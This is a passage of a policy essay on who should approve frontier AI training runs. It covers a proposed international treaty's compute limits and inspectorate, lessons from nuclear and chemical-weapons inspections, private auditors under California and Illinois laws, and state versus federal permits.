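The treaty's ban would start at a hundredth of the Hawley and Blumenthal bill's compute threshold. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and five years to reach 10^24, which is why the limit is so low. Rahman's results suggest, however, that it needs strengthening. The treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms, because otherwise developers could keep improving models without more compute.

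Limits this low would require officials to watch far more people than permits for a few dozen frontier runs would. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the monitoring, but think it is less dangerous than letting perhaps one to ten people control a superintelligence. That comparison is reasonable if superintelligence is close and somebody could control it, but less persuasive to anyone who doubts either. Even people who accept it should want courts to supervise the monitoring of researchers.

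The treaty would also presume that anyone who exceeded its limits without authorisation was trying to build superintelligence. Inspectors would not have to prove intent, but a dispute about counting operations would become much more serious. A government that wanted an excuse to sanction or attack a rival's data centre would have an interest in the inspectors' findings.

### Lessons from nuclear safeguards

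The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the model for Belfield's agency, checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Governments declare what they have, and inspectors check those declarations using measurements, seals and cameras. For plutonium, the agency aims to detect the loss of 8 kilograms, roughly enough for one bomb. AI inspectors could use a similar threshold, measured in chips or FLOP.

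Politics can affect how a discrepancy is judged. Inspectors report to a board of 35 governments, which votes on whether a country is in non-compliance, a term the agency's statute does not define. In 2004 the board learned that South Korean scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium, some of it close to weapons grade. It expressed serious concern but made no finding of non-compliance. The next year it found Iran non-compliant by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions. The difference may be justified because Iran had hidden a much larger programme for many years, but South Korea's alliance with the United States may also have influenced the board.

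Governments can trade their votes too. In January 2006 the American ambassador to India said publicly that a planned nuclear deal between the two countries would die in Congress if India did not vote against Iran. India voted against Iran the following month, though it denied that the warning was the reason. In 2008, after American lobbying, the countries that export nuclear technology agreed to sell to India, although it had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept some of its reactors closed to inspectors. Chip-producing countries could make a similar exception for a friendly country that had not been certified.

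The inspected country also has some influence. In 2023 Iran barred several of the agency's most experienced inspectors, as its safeguards agreement allowed. The five countries that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers accept inspections only voluntarily. An AI agency could not copy that voluntary arrangement, because inspections would matter most in the United States and China.

### The removal of José Bustani

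Member states can also pressure the person in charge. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the first head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which inspects chemical plants and the destruction of weapons. In 2000 its members unanimously reappointed him until 2005. In 2002 the United States, which paid about 22% of the budget, accused him of mismanagement and demanded his removal. Bustani said the real reason was his attempt to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty, which would have sent inspectors there while the United States was preparing for war.

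In April 2002 the members dismissed Bustani by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. In July 2003 the International Labour Organization's administrative tribunal, which hears employment disputes at many international bodies, ruled the dismissal unlawful, reasoning that officials could not be independent if member states could remove them at will. The tribunal awarded him his remaining salary and €50,000 in damages, but he never returned to the job, and the United States had already invaded Iraq by the time of the ruling.

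Powerful members do not always get their way. The Bush administration also opposed a third term for Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's head, who had disputed its claims about Iraq's nuclear programme. Other governments supported him, and the board reappointed him in 2005.

MIRI's draft would give an AI inspectorate less protection than Bustani had. The inspectorate's council, at first only the United States and China, could recall the director-general, and any member could veto technical decisions. Scher and colleagues want the two countries to have this control because they think neither would join without it. They may be right, but a veto would let either country block a finding against itself or an ally. In November 2017 Russia used its veto in the UN Security Council to end a joint investigation that had blamed the Syrian government, a Russian ally, for chemical attacks. The next year members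 of the chemical weapons organisation, where no country has a veto, voted 82 to 24 to let its staff identify the attackers.

An AI treaty could keep the veto over sanctions but not extend it to the inspectors' findings. The director-general would publish each finding before the council met, and would serve a single fixed term that could be cut short only if an independent panel found misconduct. The United States and China could still refuse to punish a violation, but the finding would already be public.

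## Sharing the decision with private evaluators and states

A treaty would give other governments some power over AI training. Congress could also share that power at home, by having private evaluators judge developers' safety plans or by letting states require their own permits. The president cannot dismiss a private auditor or a governor, so the White House would have less control over either than over a federal agency. But auditors usually depend for income on the companies they audit, and state officials can refuse a permit for a bad reason just as federal officials can.

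### Ball's case against a central regulator

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked on AI in the Trump White House, argues against giving one government agency charge of AI. He starts from public choice economics, which treats regulators as people with their own interests. Companies try to profit by shaping the rules, which economists call rent-seeking. They often succeed without corrupting anyone, because officials who know less than a company's engineers tend to defer to them.

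Ball worries at least as much about groups outside the industry. AI threatens the incomes of teachers, doctors, lawyers, media companies and others. An agency that regulated all of AI would give them one place to lobby for rules that slow AI down, such as a requirement that a licensed professional check its work. Choosing between lawyers' incomes and cheaper legal advice is a political decision, and Ball thinks legislatures should make it openly instead of leaving it to a supposedly technical agency. He also objects that a government regulator is a monopoly, so nobody can go elsewhere if it is slow or incompetent.

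The argument about lawyers and teachers applies mainly to a regulator with broad powers. If a permit body may consider only the size of a training run and the developer's security and testing plans, a bar association has little to gain from lobbying it. The association could still push for delays to hold off competition from new models, but it would have to justify them on security grounds. Congress also keeps the choice between competing interests if the statute lists the harms the regulator may consider. Both of Ball's objections apply to a law as open-ended as the Sanders and Casar bill.

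However, regulatory capture may be worse when only a few developers need approval. Those five to ten developers would employ most of the experts the agency needed, and other industries would have less reason to lobby against them. Ball notes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that keep out competitors. But they have mostly launched their products without needing a permit, so their record is weak evidence of how they would behave if they needed one.

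### Private evaluators under a public licence

Under Ball's proposal, a government commission would license several private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers once a year. Developers could choose whether to join and which body to use. A certified developer could not be sued under tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, when someone else misused its model. It would lose that protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

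To discourage developers from choosing the most lenient evaluator, the commission could revoke a negligent evaluator's licence, and every developer that evaluator had certified would then lose protection. This would also make it awkward for a president to attack a critic's evaluator, because his allies might use the same one. But if one evaluator certified three of the largest developers, the commission might never dare to revoke its licence.

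Ball would not give the commission broad power to write rules, and would have Congress and the president each appoint some of its members. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president could probably dismiss his own appointees at will. Congress probably could not appoint any members, because the Supreme Court held in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) that Congress may not appoint officials who enforce the law.

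A developer could decline to join Ball's scheme and train its model anyway, so the scheme is not an approval gate. Congress could turn it into one by requiring a certificate before a large training run. A private evaluator could advise on whether to grant the certificate, but a government official would probably have to make the final decision. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court accepted a private company's role in running a telephone subsidy because the FCC remained in charge.

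Presidents can also pressure private firms. In 2025 nine large law firms promised President Trump a total of nearly $1 billion in free legal work, after he issued orders punishing firms he disliked. Four firms sued instead and won in the trial courts. An AI evaluator that needed government contracts or security clearances would face the same choice between making a deal and suing.

### The California and Illinois laws

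California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditors on September 9, 2026. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to develop, by 2028, a way of designating expert evaluators, called independent verification organizations. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom, an organization where Ball was a fellow, as the source of the bill, and describes an earlier version with a new state commission. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), has no commission and no protection from lawsuits. It doesn't require anyone to hire an evaluator, and it lets courts treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

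AB 1405 covers audits of the controls that companies need to comply with state law. From 2029, nobody may sell or conduct one without registering with the same agency. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists the conditions, which mostly concern independence. For example, an auditor may not assign anyone who held a responsible job in the audited work during the previous 12 months. An earlier draft also barred auditors from working for the company for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars them only from seeking or accepting a job there during the audit, so they could join the company soon after it ends.

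Illinois went further in SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July. The Act requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained on more than 10^26 operations to have an independent audit every year from 2028.

| Law | Who accredits the evaluator | Who pays | Who can withdraw accreditation |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | The Government Operations Agency | The company, at market rates | The same agency |
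| California AB 1405 | Nobody, but auditors must register with the agency | The company | The agency can remove an auditor from the register |
| Illinois SB 315 | Nobody | The developer | Nobody, and the developer can choose a new auditor each year |

All three laws let the developer pay the evaluator. SB 813 and SB 315 forbid payments that depend on the result, but a developer can still hire a more agreeable evaluator next time.

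Politicians have more influence in California, where the governor appoints and can dismiss the head of the agency. Under SB 813, the agency's procedures for suspending an evaluator must account for any conduct that reasonably casts doubt on the evaluator's "integrity, objectivity, or competence". A governor could stretch those words to cover an evaluator that had embarrassed a company friendly to the governor. AB 1405 gives an auditor written notice and a chance to fix or contest the problem before removal, and SB 813 should have included the same protections.

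The Illinois audit checks whether a developer has followed the Act's requirements, including its own published safety plan. The auditor does not decide whether a model is safe enough, and a bad report does not stop a training run. The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy. Anthropic's draft federal bill would at least require evaluators to warn the government directly about an imminent threat. A developer that skips the Illinois audit faces a fine of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that, which the largest companies could easily afford.

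Megan Stokes of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, worries that people will treat the audit as a "seal of approval", according to CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*. The group's members have an interest in avoiding audits, but her worry is fair when no public body checks the auditors.

The White House accord of September 29, 2026 requires even less of developers. The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia agreed to use independent external auditors and to have a committee of each company's board oversee the reports. The pledge is voluntary and non-binding, as CBS News reports, so a company could dismiss its auditor without breaking any law. Officials could still find ways to punish a company that did not comply, as they could with the voluntary model reviews under the June order.

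### When the client pays the certifier

Aviation shows how a paying client can influence a certifier. The Federal Aviation Administration delegates much of the work of certifying Boeing's aircraft to people Boeing employs and pays. The 737 MAX had new flight-control software that could push the plane's nose down because of one faulty sensor. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

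A House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had once taken more than 10 seconds to respond to the software in a simulator, and had considered the result catastrophic. Some Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that anyone had told the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents in this role said they had perceived possible undue pressure. The committee also found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own experts to suit Boeing, so doing all the work inside the agency might not have prevented the crashes.

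Congress responded in December 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve each of these employees individually and making it illegal for supervisors at manufacturers of large aircraft to interfere with their work, though Boeing still pays the employees.

In Europe, makers of riskier medical devices need a certificate from a "notified body", usually a private company that the manufacturer chooses and pays. National authorities designate these bodies and can withdraw the designation. The German notified body TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. It visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and never examined the company's business records or had the implants tested. In 2010 French inspectors found that PIP had been filling implants with industrial silicone.

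PIP deliberately deceived its certifier, so the fees may not have caused the failure. A public inspector who announced every visit could have missed the fraud too. But a certifier that wants to keep a client has little reason to arrive unannounced. A 2017 EU regulation requires surprise audits at least once every five years and limits how long the same person may lead a manufacturer's audits. Manufacturers must also disclose whether another notified body has refused them, which makes it harder to shop for a lenient one.

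### Assigned evaluators, pooled fees and liability

The best evidence on who should pay private evaluators comes from an experiment with 473 factories in Gujarat, India, published in 2013 by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan. Factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. Those auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

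The researchers made these changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Pollution is also easier to recheck than the quality of an AI safety plan. Even so, the effect was large, and Gujarat later adopted random assignment.

Another remedy is to make evaluators pay for harm they should have prevented. In 2021 a French appeals court held TÜV Rheinland liable to women who had received PIP implants. Liability gives an evaluator a financial reason to be honest only if:

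q × D > l × R

Here q is the chance that a false certificate leads to a successful lawsuit, D is the damages, l is the added chance that an honest report loses the client, and R is the value of that client's future fees. Suppose the future fees are worth $50 million and an honest report raises the chance of losing them by 50 percentage points. Honesty then costs the evaluator $25 million on average. If a false certificate has a 5% chance of leading to a successful lawsuit, the damages must exceed $500 million to outweigh that loss, and most evaluators would go bankrupt before paying that much. If officials assign evaluators by lottery, an evaluator loses no business by reporting honestly, so much smaller damages are enough.

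An AI permit law could therefore assign evaluators by lottery and pay them from a common fund. Illinois already charges each large developer a share of the cost of administering its Act, and could collect audit fees the same way. But a lottery gives power to whoever decides which evaluators may enter it. If only three firms were qualified, an official could choose the winner by suspending the other two. An evaluator should therefore stay in the lottery until a judge or an independent panel has heard its case.

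### States as a second gate

State permits would be most valuable if federal approval failed as a safeguard. If the president ordered federal officials to approve an ally's poorly secured training run, and the data centre were in a state with its own permit law, the governor's officials could still refuse. The president cannot dismiss them, so they provide a more independent check than a second federal department. But governors also have donors and enemies, and one who hoped to run for president might be tempted to block an unpopular company.

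A developer could avoid a state training permit by moving the run to another state. States have more influence over the sale of models, because few companies would give up customers in California or New York. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, argues that the laws of California, New York and Illinois are similar enough to form a national standard in practice. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), from the law firm Skadden, emphasises that Illinois goes significantly further by requiring audits. Both descriptions are reasonable, because a developer that meets the strictest state's requirements will often satisfy the others.

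Permits are harder to combine, because the strictest state could stop a sale or a training run that every other government had approved. If a federal office and three states each wrongly and independently refused 20% of good applications, a developer with a good application that needed all four permits would be blocked 59% of the time. States may also disagree about who needs a permit. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that two states with the same compute threshold might count synthetic data or failed runs differently, so that only one state's rule covered a particular model.

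Illinois has a promising way to back up federal oversight without a second set of rules. Its emergency management agency must identify federal rules that are at least roughly equivalent to the state's, and developers may comply with those instead. If the federal rules become too weak, the agency must update its list. A developer that chooses this option and breaks the federal rules also violates the Illinois Act, so the state's attorney general could seek penalties even if federal officials did nothing.

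### Federal pre-emption

Congress can override state law with federal law, which is called pre-emption. It could end the states' role by forbidding them to regulate the subject at all, or it could set a minimum standard and let them go further. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge such laws in court, since an executive order cannot cancel them by itself.

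People can support national rules without wanting to override the states. Newsom and major AI companies have both urged Congress to set national standards, as MLex (2026) reported in September, while Pritzker wants federal rules that build on state laws without replacing them. Stokes says that conflicting state laws would be costly and would hurt start-ups. That is a good reason for one set of rules, particularly for training, because a model trained in one state can affect people in all of them. But if Congress overrode the states and a president then took control of the federal approval process, no state could stop an approval he had arranged for a friend.

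Pre-emption can also leave states other grounds for refusing a project. Federal law reserves nuclear safety for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Commission* (1983) the Supreme Court let California block new reactors for economic reasons. A state that could not regulate AI safety might similarly cite electricity use to refuse a data centre, even if that was not its real reason.

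Congress could make pre-emption conditional, suspending state permit laws only while the federal body has a quorum, meets its deadlines and publishes its reasons. A court should decide whether the body has met these conditions, since its head would have an incentive to say that it has.

A simpler compromise would be to require one federal permit and let state attorneys general sue developers that train without it or break its conditions. State attorneys general already have a similar power under the federal law on children's online privacy. Developers would not need a second permit, and federal officials could no longer protect a favored developer simply by failing to investigate. A partisan attorney general could still bring a weak case against a disliked company, but would have to prove to a federal judge that the company broke the federal rules.
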